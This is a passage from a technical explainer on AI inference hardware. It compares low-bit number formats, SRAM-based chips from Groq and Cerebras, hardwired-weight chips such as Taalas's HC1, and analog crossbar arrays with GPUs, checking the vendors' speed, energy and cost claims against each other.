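The share of the gain assigned to each factor also depends partly on what is measured. The Next Platform, reporting on the same work, attributes a factor of 4 to number formats and 100 to architecture. Using a quarter of the bits cuts a number's storage by a factor of 4, but it shrinks a multiplier by a factor of about 16, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

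The gain from using fewer bits per number is running out. Nvidia's recent chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Going from 8 bits to 4 could shrink multipliers to about a quarter of their size, but it only halves memory traffic. Going from 4 bits to one bit per weight would reduce that traffic by at most another factor of four.

Accuracy also drops "precipitously" if designers simply replace 8-bit numbers with 4-bit ones, Dally told The Next Platform. This happens because a few large values set the scale for all the others. If the largest weight is 10 and a 4-bit integer can represent only −7 to 7, the steps are about 1.4 apart and every weight between −0.7 and 0.7 becomes zero. Nvidia gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that a large value reduces precision only in its own group. An 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers adds half a bit per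 number. Spacing the values unevenly also helps. In one of Dally's examples, the worst rounding error is 33 percent with 4-bit integers and 9 percent with a 4-bit logarithmic format, whose steps grow with the size of the number.

An Nvidia test chip that used 4-bit numbers with separate scales reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule on BERT, an older language model, with negligible loss of accuracy. Dally lists 9 trillion for the H100 at 8 bits. A product is unlikely to match that tenfold gain, because the test chip measures only 0.153 square millimetres, half its inputs were zero, and it ran at its lowest voltage, where its clock runs at less than a tenth of its maximum speed. The H100 figure is also high, since even the chip's peak rate with sparsity, divided by 700 watts, is only 5.7 trillion operations per joule.

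**Complex instructions.** With overhead at 16 percent, this gain is nearly used up for matrix multiplication.

**Manufacturing.** This can continue, but it contributed only 2.5-fold in a decade.

**Sparsity.** The factor of two applies when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so developers have to prune the network to fit this pattern. Dally hopes to skip more weights, and also zeros among the inputs. Advertised speeds already exceed those reached in practice. According to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), Cerebras quotes 125 quadrillion operations a second for its chip on the assumption that seven of every eight can be skipped. Without sparsity, the rate is 15.6 quadrillion.

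Another factor of a thousand from these sources looks very unlikely, but a factor of ten is plausible. Most of it would come from 4-bit formats, sparsity and better manufacturing, and some of it is already in products.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

None of this does much for decoding, where the H200 in the earlier example spent nearly all its time reading weights from HBM. Groq and Cerebras avoid those reads by storing the weights mainly in static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that other processors use for caches. The SRAM sits among the arithmetic circuits, so the wires are short and a chip can read thousands of small blocks at once.

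Groq spreads a model over many modest chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs). Nvidia now sells them, and lists the current Groq 3 as having 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, so each LPU can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds. A model with 31 billion weights at 8 bits each would fill 62 LPUs. Even if they worked one at a time, they would read all the weights in 0.21 milliseconds, while an H200 would take 6.5 milliseconds.

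With so many chips, coordination could easily take more time than the memory saves. Groq addresses this by making every operation take a known number of clock cycles. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) explains that the compiler, the software that translates the model for the chip, schedules all the calculations and all the traffic between LPUs in advance. The chips therefore need little scheduling hardware and don't have to check whether a neighbour is ready.

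Cerebras instead makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of processors. Wiring crosses the gaps where the cuts would go. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, over 4,000 times the H200's bandwidth. Some of the chip's 970,000 small cores are always defective, so the company enables 900,000 and routes signals around the rest.

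A large model still needs several wafers, and the connection between them is slow, at 150 gigabytes a second. This adds little delay because each wafer holds a consecutive set of layers, so only a short list of numbers crosses between wafers for each token. If each crossing takes 5 microseconds, a model on 20 wafers takes about 0.1 milliseconds longer per token.

### What on-chip memory costs

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Xie and colleagues report that it covers half of the WSE-3's 46,225 square millimetres, or about 525 square millimetres per gigabyte. At that density, the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 8B would need about 8,400 square millimetres, ten times the area of an H100. A single stack of HBM holds 36 GB, and the largest current GPUs have eight stacks, for a total of 288 GB. That is 6.5 times the 44 GB on a whole WSE-3 wafer.

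The wafer costs about $20,000 to manufacture, but Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a complete CS-3, the computer built around it, cost $450,000. Much of this goes on custom equipment to deliver about 25 kilowatts to a single piece of silicon and remove the heat. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) calculate in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that an operator would need about 20 systems to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, at all with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The KV caches take up much of the systems' memory.

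Cerebras's wafer is full, so adding SRAM would displace arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer two generations from now.

High speed also doesn't imply low energy use. A CS-3 running Llama 3.1 8B for one user at 1,800 tokens a second would use about 13 joules per token if it drew its full 23 kilowatts. An H200 at its ideal speed and full power would use 2.4 joules. The CS-3 would have to serve at least five users at once to match the energy per token of an H200 serving one, and far more to match an H200 with a large batch.

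### Etched's different bet

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip specialised for the Transformer architecture. It stores the weights in HBM, as a GPU does, but leaves out circuits that a Transformer doesn't need and uses the space for more multipliers.

More multipliers help when a model reads long prompts or processes very large batches of short texts. They would barely speed up a reply to a single user, because the chip has to wait for the weights to arrive from memory. Etched's chip is also more vulnerable to a change in model architecture than Groq's and Cerebras's chips, which remain programmable.

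### Fast inference becomes a product

On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, moved to Nvidia with other staff, while Groq continued as an independent company under a new chief executive. CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, but according to The American Bazaar neither company commented on the figure. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) puts Groq's previous valuation at about $7 billion.

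Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026 as a companion to its Rubin GPUs. By late August, the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs, was in full production, and the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. GPUs process the prompt and can also handle attention during decoding, because their HBM has room for the KV cache. The LPUs do most of the rest. According to ServeTheHome, adding LPUs raises the highest speed for one user up to fivefold, but total throughput per watt falls as they take on more of the work. GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

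OpenAI, Cerebras's largest customer, announced a partnership with the company on January 14, 2026, under which Cerebras has to supply 750 megawatts of computing by 2028. The first result, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, followed four weeks later. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it was a smaller version of OpenAI's coding model. In August the companies moved on to a full-sized frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes a limited preview of it on Cerebras hardware. In Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, the model finished 5.6 times faster than the standard service. Amazon and AMD are also working with Cerebras on systems, which *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) describes as splitting inference between two kinds of chip.

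Unlike a fleet of GPUs, such a split fixes the ratio of prompt-reading chips to decoding chips at purchase, but the best ratio keeps changing. Reasoning models, for instance, increased the share of work spent on decoding.

Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports the company's own speed figure for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token.

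| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,800 | Cerebras; Willison saw 1,833 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | 450 | Cerebras |
| Cerebras, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | Cerebras |
| Cerebras CS-4, August 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Groq 3 LPX, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of context | 3,400 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |

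The rows describe different models, so they can't be used to rank the hardware. The Groq result is the most informative because an outside firm measured it with a long text. Nvidia describes it as four times the speed of the nearest alternative. Xie and colleagues consider about 100 tokens a second per user realistic for frontier models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They expected around 2,000 from the CS-3 and 4,000 from the CS-4, but the 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that large commercial models run much slower than that.

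Cerebras also advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPUs, with up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that the GPU comparison covers one model and unnamed GPU systems. The tenfold claim is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' estimate that each wafer now draws nearly twice the power for twice the speed, which would mean performance per watt has hardly changed. A tenfold gain might hold at speeds close to the CS-3's limit, where the CS-3 could serve very few users.

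### The gap measured from a current accelerator

The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the baseline. At rated power, the Haswell CPU in Google's comparison could perform about 0.018 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The H100 can perform 2.9 trillion without sparsity, about 160 times as many. A new chip with a thousandfold advantage over that CPU would have only a sixfold advantage over the H100.

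The same effect appears in the speed for one user. A chip a thousand times faster than a typical CPU would run Llama 3 8B at about 3,000 tokens a second. That is ten times the H200's limit but less than twice the speed Cerebras offered in 2024.

The H100 and H200 are no longer the newest GPUs. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, delivers 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times when each gets 120. Much of the 100-fold gain is due to H100s performing poorly at that speed, but designers of native hardware still have to compete with the GB300 because customers can buy it.

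The largest remaining gap is in energy use at small batch sizes. An H200 serving one user still uses hundreds of times the minimum energy the arithmetic requires. Cerebras's wafer is six times faster but uses even more energy unless several users share it. Native hardware has far less to gain in large matrix multiplications, where GPUs are already near that minimum.

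## Chips with a trained model hardwired into them

Groq and Cerebras chips store a model's weights in rewritable memory beside the arithmetic circuits. A hardwired chip builds the weights into the circuits themselves, so it never has to fetch them. One such chip exists, Taalas's HC1. Researchers published two other designs in 2025 and predicted that they would be about 50 and 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Both predictions compare the design with a GPU that does little or no batching. Most of the gain disappears when the GPU serves many users at once, although the HC1 is still far faster for a single user.

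### Multiplying by a known number

A general multiplier has to handle any weight, so most of its circuitry is unnecessary if the designer knows the weight in advance. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives the example of 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8. Dividing by 4 or 8 only requires shifting the wires, so a circuit can multiply by 0.375 with a single adder of about 16 logic gates, while a general multiplier needs about 250. Subtraction can also simplify the circuit, since multiplying by 7 takes two additions as 4 + 2 + 1 but only one subtraction as 8 − 1. A weight of zero needs no circuit, and Li estimates that 15 to 25 percent of the weights in a typical compressed model are small enough to round to zero.

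The saving is also large for very short numbers. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that multiplying by a fixed 4-bit weight takes 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth of what a general 4-bit multiplier needs. But the chip must still add the product to a running sum, which brings the total to more than 200 transistors per weight.

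An ordinary accelerator stores its weights in compact memory and reuses the same multipliers, whereas a fully hardwired chip would need a separate circuit for each of several billion weights. Li tried a small network of 16,384 weights on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can rewire. The hardwired version needed 15 times as much logic as a version that stored its weights, and it did not fit on the chip. Liu and colleagues laid out a block of 131,072 weights in 5-nanometre technology, and the constant multipliers took up 14 times the area of the SRAM that would hold the same weights. Hardwiring a language model therefore requires a denser method than giving each weight its own constant multiplier.

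Read-only memory (ROM) takes up less chip area per bit than SRAM. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit because it has to hold its value and also accept a new one. Mask ROM needs only one, because it represents each bit by the presence or absence of a connection. It is named after the photomask, the patterned plate that a factory uses to print one layer of a chip. Li puts ROM at 0.12 square micrometres per bit in 28-nanometre technology and SRAM at 0.3, a factor of 2.5. Wright and colleagues cite an example where the factor is more than ten. The ratio depends on the manufacturing process and on how many bits each cell holds, and Electronics For You gives about four bits per cell as typical of Taalas's approach. Mask ROM also uses almost no power when idle, while SRAM constantly leaks current.

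### How the HC1 works

The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Ljubisa Bajic, a co-founder of Taalas, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits of a weight and also does the multiplication. Taalas has said that the computation is fully digital but has not disclosed how the transistor does both.

The chip's specifications make this claim more believable than it sounds. According to Taalas, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, made in a 6-nanometre process. Including all the SRAM and control circuits, that is about 6.6 transistors for each of the 8 billion weights. Storing even a 3-bit weight in SRAM would take 18 transistors. The weights must therefore share most of their arithmetic circuits. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the chip could calculate all 16 possible products of an input once, and each weight's transistor could select the right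 one. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, 16 products per input would replace 4,096 multiplications. There aren't enough transistors for an adder per weight either, so the chip presumably works through each layer in many steps.

Taalas left some writable memory on the chip. SRAM holds the KV cache and small adapters, which let a customer fine-tune the model without changing its fixed weights. With an adapter, a layer computes

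Wx + B(Ax)

W is the hardwired table of weights, and A and B are much smaller tables in SRAM. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, an adapter of typical size (A with 16 rows and B with 16 columns) has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. An adapter of this size can change a model's style or specialise it for a task, but it can't turn an old model into a new one.

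Taalas changes only two of the chip's layers to put a different model on it. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor who worked on the chip's software, reports that the company needs about two months to turn a model it has never seen into working cards. The first product took 24 people and $30 million, which is very little for a chip of this size.

### The HC1's speed and what it cost in quality

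Taalas gives the HC1's speed as more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. Taalas measured this itself, but heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* supports the figure, describing a trial of the public demonstration that reached almost 16,000. For the same model, heise online lists 1,936 tokens a second for Cerebras, 916 for SambaNova (another maker of AI chips), 609 for Groq and about 230 for Nvidia's H200. The HC1 is about nine times as fast as Cerebras and 74 times as fast as the H200.

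Some of the HC1's lead over the H200 comes from storing the weights in fewer bits. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes Taalas describing its model as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters." A 3-bit number has only eight possible values. An H200 that stored the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 could in principle reach 1,200 tokens a second for one user, and the HC1 would still be 14 times as fast.

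The short numbers clearly hurt the quality of the answers. The Kaitchup, whose author worked on the quantisation, acknowledges this but considers it the easy part to fix and expects later chips to be much more faithful to the original model. That may well be right, since 4-bit weights with carefully chosen scales lose much less quality. For now, though, the loss makes the comparison too favourable to the HC1, because a GPU operator willing to accept the same loss could gain speed by running a smaller model.

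The length of the text is a more lasting problem. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a test with 2,000 tokens in total takes up about 0.26 GB. At the density of Cerebras's SRAM, this would cover about 140 square millimetres, a sixth of the HC1. A cache for 128,000 tokens would cover about 9,000 square millimetres, or eleven whole HC1s. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve these areas, but the longer cache would still need more than five HC1s. Designers of a chip like this have to restrict users to fairly short texts, spread the cache over many chips, or add the kind of external memory the chip was meant to avoid. Long chains of reasoning need a large cache, yet they are among the tasks that would benefit most from fast decoding.

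### Weights made of wire

Liu and colleagues started from a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, with about 120 billion weights. They calculated that giving each weight its own constant multiplier would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, divided among more than 200 chips. Each chip would need its own set of photomasks because it would hold different weights. At about $30 million per set, the masks alone would cost more than $6 billion.

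The proposed solution, called Metal-Embedding, stores the weights in the wiring above the transistors. Many of a neuron's inputs have the same weight, because each neuron in GPT-oss has up to 2,880 inputs but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. The circuit for a neuron therefore has 16 regions, one for each value, and a metal wire encodes each input's weight by connecting the input to the region for that value.

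Suppose a neuron has five inputs. The inputs 5, 1 and 6 have a weight of 3, and the inputs 2 and 3 have a weight of −2. An ordinary circuit would do five multiplications:

3×5 + 3×1 + 3×6 − 2×2 − 2×3 = 26

The hardwired neuron adds the inputs in each region first and then multiplies only twice:

3×(5 + 1 + 6) − 2×(2 + 3) = 36 − 10 = 26

It also avoids most of the work of adding, because the inputs arrive one bit at a time, lowest bit first. In binary, 5, 1 and 6 are 101, 001 and 110.

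1. The lowest bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the region counts two ones. Each stands for 1, which makes 2.
2. The middle bits are 0, 0 and 1, so it counts a single one. This stands for 2.
3. The highest bits are 1, 0 and 1, so it counts two ones. Each stands for 4, which makes 8.

This gives the correct total, 12, and the region only had to count. In the full-size neuron, 16 small multipliers replace 2,880, and counters replace most of a very large tree of adders. The method depends on the weights having few distinct values. Nvidia's 4-bit formats would complicate it, because their separate scales could give different values to two weights with the same four bits.

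This arrangement needs about a fifteenth of the area of constant multipliers. It is only 5 percent smaller than SRAM holding the same weights, but it also does the arithmetic within that area.

The wiring method saves money in a second way, by letting different chips share most of their masks. A 5-nanometre chip has about 70 mask layers, and the lowest ones, which form the transistors and the finest wires, need the most expensive masks. Liu and colleagues put the weights in the upper metal layers, where the wires are coarser, so all 16 chips in their system can share the masks for 60 of the 70 layers.

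| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Masks, with a constant multiplier for every weight | over $6 billion |
| Masks, with weights in the wiring but a full set for each of 16 chips | $480 million |
| Masks, with 60 of 70 layers shared | $65 million |
| Complete first version, including masks, wafers, packaging, licences and design tools | $184 million |
| New weights for the same architecture | $44.3 million |

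The last figure applies only if the new model has the same structure as the old one, because a model with more or wider layers would need a new design. For other models, Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version would cost $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. The Llama figure is close to what Taalas spent on the HC1, which gives the estimates some credibility.

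Nobody has manufactured the chip. The group completed a detailed layout that passed the standard design checks at a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, estimated its power use from simulated activity, and simulated the links between chips. This is more thorough than most proposals of this kind, but it doesn't establish how many working chips a factory would get from a wafer. The group leaves spare circuits and error correction to future work.

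### A design for laptops

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture is designed for personal computers. A chip made in cheap 28-nanometre technology would contain the fixed weights, and the computer's processor would store the KV cache and calculate attention. Li predicts that the chip would need 4.05 picojoules for each weight used, compared with 201 for an Nvidia A100 at 8 bits. The claimed 50-fold gain comes from this comparison.

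The evidence for this design is much weaker. The energy figures come from an analytical model written in Python. The only hardware tests were on the FPGA, where 64 general multipliers used 1.8 times as much logic as 64 hardwired ones. The model predicts a much larger ratio, 4.85, for a custom chip. The baseline may explain part of the gap. Li gives 200 to 300 gates for a general 8-bit multiplier in one place and 1,180 for a multiply-accumulate unit in another. With the lower figure, the predicted ratio would be only about 1.4.

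The area estimate is harder to accept. Li assigns 243 gates, or roughly 1,000 transistors, to each hardwired multiply-accumulate. A model with 1.1 billion weights would then need about a trillion transistors, 20 times as many as the HC1 has. Yet Li expects it to fit on 520 square millimetres, less than the area of the HC1, even though its transistors would be far larger. Li gets this figure only by treating the weights as bits in a ROM, whereas the energy calculation treats them as separate arithmetic circuits, so the two estimates describe different chips.

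Li's baseline assumes that an A100 GPU fetches a weight again each time it uses it. That is reasonable for a laptop with one user, but A100s are mostly used in data centres. There, sharing each fetch among a batch of about 66 users would reduce the GPU's energy to 4 picojoules per weight used, the same as the hardwired chip's.

The computer's own processor would also limit the system. Li expects 10 to 20 tokens a second in practice, because attention would take much longer than the fixed layers. Li estimates that the whole system would draw 7 to 12 watts, which works out at 0.35 to 1.2 joules per token. An H200 serving one user with 8-bit weights at its ideal speed would use about 1.2 joules per token. Li claims that the complete system would be 10 to 15 times more efficient than a GPU, but compares only watts, without accounting for the many more tokens the GPU would produce in the same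 time.

### Comparison with a well-batched GPU

Liu and colleagues predict that their 16-chip system would produce 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the 45 tokens a second they measured for an H100 on a real server. They describe the H100's settings as tuned for the best throughput, but its speed is remarkably low. With about 5 billion weights in use per token, at 4 bits each, an H100 could in principle produce about 1,300 tokens a second even for a single user.

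Their comparison with Cerebras has a similar problem. The figure they list for its WSE-3 chip, 2,940 tokens a second, came from the company's public cloud service and appears to be the speed for one user. The hardwired system's figure is a total for 216 users, each of whom would get about 1,160 tokens a second, less than half the Cerebras speed.

The table below recomputes the comparison in tokens per joule. The GPU rows marked "ideal" assume the chip always reads its memory at full speed, as in the earlier H200 example. All GPU rows use 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, the figure Liu and colleagues give for an H100 with its share of the server. The Kaitchup reports about 2.5 kilowatts for a server with ten HC1 cards, or 250 watts per card. The Llama rows assume texts that grow from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the GPT-oss rows assume 2,000 tokens.

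| Hardware | Model and weights | Users | Tokens per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.18 | Nvidia's speed |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 400 | 16 | ideal |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 400 | 31 | ideal |
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B, 3- and 6-bit | 1 | 68 | Taalas's speed |
| H100 | GPT-oss 120B, 4-bit | not stated | 0.035 | measured by Liu and colleagues |
| H100 | GPT-oss 120B, 4-bit | 100 | 3.4 | ideal |
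| Eight linked H100s | GPT-oss 120B, 4-bit | 3,200 | 15 | ideal, ignoring delays between chips |
| Liu and colleagues' design | GPT-oss 120B, 4-bit | 216 | 36 | simulated |

When serving one user, the HC1 produces nearly 400 times as many tokens per joule as the H200. When the H200 runs a full batch, the HC1's advantage is only two to four times. The GPT-oss design's gain falls from 1,047 times to about ten times against one well-used H100, and to less than three times against a server with eight H100s. Linking GPUs helps because they share one copy of the weights, which leaves more memory for users' caches.

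These ratios are rough. Real GPUs don't reach their ideal speed, and if they ran at half of it, the hardwired chips' advantages would double. On the other hand, half of GPT-oss's layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so its caches are smaller than those used for the table and GPUs could serve larger batches. The HC1 row is calculated for one user per card, and the result would be better if several users could share a card.

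The GPUs are also slower for each user when they run efficiently. Each user in a batch of 400 on the H200 would get 50 to 100 tokens a second, while the HC1's user gets 17,000. A GPU operator has to choose between low energy per token and high speed for one user, whereas the HC1 provides both for short texts and a small model. This combination is a stronger argument for the chip than its efficiency alone.

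Hardwired chips have little or no energy advantage over GPUs when processing prompts. At its peak arithmetic rate, an H100 running GPT-oss could process about 99,000 prompt tokens a second, or 76 per joule. Even at half that rate, it would match Liu and colleagues' design, which processes 36 tokens per joule and passes prompt tokens through the same circuits as generated tokens.

### What this does to the cost estimate

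Liu and colleagues are more cautious about cost than about energy. They estimate that their design, with new weights every year, would deliver 8.57 times as much throughput per dollar as H100s over three years. The gain is far below a thousandfold because the masks and design work cost so much. The estimate still uses the H100 baseline of 45 tokens a second.

Their calculation compares a rack of eight hardwired systems, costing $274.8 million over three years, with 10,000 H100s costing $530.4 million. The rack would produce about 2 million tokens a second. If each H100 produced 4,500 tokens a second, the ideal rate for a batch of 100, about 450 of them could match the rack. Those 450 would cost $24 million at the same price per GPU, so the hardwired rack would be about 12 times as expensive.

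Most of its cost is fixed, however, so making more copies would lower the cost per token. Even if extra racks cost nothing, an operator would need about a dozen to match the GPUs' cost per token. A dozen racks would produce 24 million tokens a second, or about 2 trillion a day, all from the same model. A few companies may have that much demand for a single model. But Liu and colleagues assume that one system would be enough for a high-volume service today, and at that scale the design would lose money.

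Taalas's economics look better because the HC1 was cheap to develop, but its cost advantage also depends on the baseline. The Kaitchup puts the HC1's cost at about 0.75 cents per million tokens and compares it with the 10 cents that Cerebras charges customers. An H100 in an ideal batch of 600 users with short texts would cost about 0.9 cents, as calculated earlier. Taalas's claim that its costs are 20 times lower than those of GPUs can therefore hold only against GPUs running much smaller batches, such as those serving users who need fast replies.

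### Attention, experts and many chips

Hardwiring removes the need to move weights, but other data must still move. In Liu and colleagues' design, the circuits that contain the weights take up 69 percent of each chip's area but use only 25 percent of its power. The on-chip memory for the KV cache uses 28 percent of the power, the connection to HBM 20 percent, links between chips 16 percent, and the units that calculate attention and other functions 11 percent. If the weight circuits used no energy, the chips would be only a third more efficient.

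The cache would dominate even more with longer texts. The 16 chips together have 5 GB of SRAM for it, enough for only about 320 tokens for each of 216 users at 16 bits per number. The rest of the cache is stored in HBM, as on a GPU. With 128,000 tokens per user, the system would have to read roughly 5 to 9 GB of cache for every token it produced. If each chip read its HBM as fast as an H100 does, total throughput would be at most 6,000 to 11,000 tokens a second, less than 5 percent of the predicted 249,960.

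Mixture-of-experts models are only partly suited to hardwired chips. GPT-oss has 128 experts per layer and uses four of them for each token. Batching is less effective for such a model on a GPU because different users need different experts. With a batch of 100, the GPU has to read nearly all the experts at each step, yet each expert serves only about three users. A hardwired chip avoids this problem because it doesn't fetch weights. It also stays cooler because most of its circuits are idle at any moment. A dense model of the same size would need far more power to run at the same rate.

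But a hardwired system needs permanent silicon for every expert, while a GPU can keep them all in cheap, dense external memory and use the same multipliers for whichever ones it needs. Bajic told The Next Platform that Taalas could fit 8 billion weights on a current-generation chip and up to 20 billion on a next-generation one. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need 84 of the current chips or 34 of the next. A model with 2 trillion weights would need 100 of the newer chips, more than the "few tens" that Bajic mentioned for models with trillions.

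Taalas has simulated such a system for DeepSeek R1. The Kaitchup reports about 12,000 tokens a second for one user and 7.6 cents per million tokens. At that speed, a token has to pass through the whole model in 83 microseconds. If 34 chips worked in sequence, each would have less than 2.5 microseconds to calculate and pass on its result. This may be feasible with the link delays of under 0.1 microseconds that Liu and colleagues assume, but not with the 5 microseconds per exchange assumed earlier for GPUs. No one has shown a hardwired model running across many chips.

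Having many different chips also complicates manufacture and repair. Each of the 34 would contain a different part of the model, so the factory would have to make 34 versions of the customised layers. An operator would need spares of every kind, whereas GPUs in a data centre are interchangeable.

### HC2 and the sale to AMD

When Taalas introduced the HC1 in February 2026, it announced two successors. The first, due in the spring, was a medium-sized reasoning model on the same chip platform. The second, planned for deployment in the winter, was a frontier model on a new generation of chips, HC2. According to heise online, HC2 would use standard 4-bit floating-point numbers, pack the weights more densely and run faster. The standard format should recover much of the lost quality. The frontier model is the harder goal because it depends on the multi-chip system, which Taalas had only simulated.

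Taalas will pursue these plans as part of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, which announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy the company (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed on November 17, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on Taalas meeting certain conditions. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total. Taalas had raised a little over $200 million from investors.

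The price shows that AMD takes the technology seriously, but AMD may value the design process as much as the chip. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) argues that AMD was also buying an experienced team and a process that turns a model into silicon in two months. That speed matters a great deal because customers can't update the chips.

AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs in complete systems, much as Nvidia now pairs Groq's chips with its own. This fits the energy figures, which show that GPUs are at least as efficient as hardwired chips at reading prompts. GPUs also have the memory for long texts and large batches. A hardwired chip is most useful for producing tokens quickly for a few users at a time, from a model its owner expects to keep in service. AMD gave no date for a combined product in its announcement.

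## Analog memory arrays and spiking chips

The hardwired chips described so far multiply and add with digital logic. An analog memory array does both in the devices that store the weights, so a few devices replace hundreds of transistors and the weights never move. IBM has run speech recognition this way with 45 million weights, at about four times the energy efficiency of an H100's peak arithmetic. Language models are still far too large for such chips, and their analog results are inexact. Spiking chips also save energy, by computing only when a neuron sends a signal.

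### How a crossbar multiplies and adds

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a small device at every crossing. The device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight, and the voltage on its row represents an input. Moore explains in *Startup and Academics Find Path to Powerful Analog AI* that the crossbar calculates using two laws of electricity. The current through each device is the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), and the currents that enter a column wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law).

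As in the systolic array example, neuron A has weights 2 and 3, neuron B has weights 4 and 1, and the inputs are 5 and 6. Let 0.1 volts represent one unit of input and 10 microsiemens (µS) one unit of weight, so one microamp (µA) represents one unit of output.

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.5 V | 20 µS passes 10 µA | 40 µS passes 20 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.6 V | 30 µS passes 18 µA | 10 µS passes 6 µA |
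| Current at the bottom | 28 µA | 26 µA |

The results, 28 and 26, are the same as the systolic array's, but all the multiplications and additions happen at once. A conductance can't be negative, so designers typically use a pair of devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

Several kinds of memory can serve as the device. Phase-change memory, which IBM uses, contains a spot of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Partly melting the material gives values in between. Resistive memory stores a value by growing or dissolving a thin conducting filament. Both keep their values without power.

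### Noise and the cost of converters

Real devices deviate from their target conductances. If both of A's devices conduct 5 percent more than intended and both of B's conduct 5 percent less, the currents become 29.4 and 24.7 µA instead of 28 and 26 µA.

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then turns each current into a number. If it covers 0 to 64 µA with 4 bits, its 16 levels are 4 µA apart and it outputs 28 and 24. With 8 bits, the levels are 0.25 µA apart and it outputs 29.5 and 24.75. The 8-bit converter records the devices' errors more exactly, which doesn't make the result more accurate. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, make the general point that the precision of the devices and inputs limits the useful precision of the output, so a modest converter is enough.

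Noise causes about the same relative error in a larger array as in a smaller one. If N devices have independent errors, the error in their total grows roughly as √N. The total would grow as N if every product were positive, but a network's weights have mixed signs, so the total also tends to grow as √N.

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of error in IBM's hardware. The largest is "programming noise", the error that always remains after the chip repeatedly writes a device, reads it back and corrects it. Conductances also drift downwards over time, vary with temperature and fluctuate between readings. More precise circuits are a poor remedy because their power and area rise exponentially with precision.

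Conversion also limits the energy savings. One conversion covers a whole column, so the conversion energy per multiply-accumulate falls as the number of rows grows. If a conversion took 2 picojoules (an assumed figure), it would add 1 pJ to each multiply-accumulate in a column with two rows, as much as the H100's matrix units use for the arithmetic itself. With 256 rows, it would add only 0.008 pJ.

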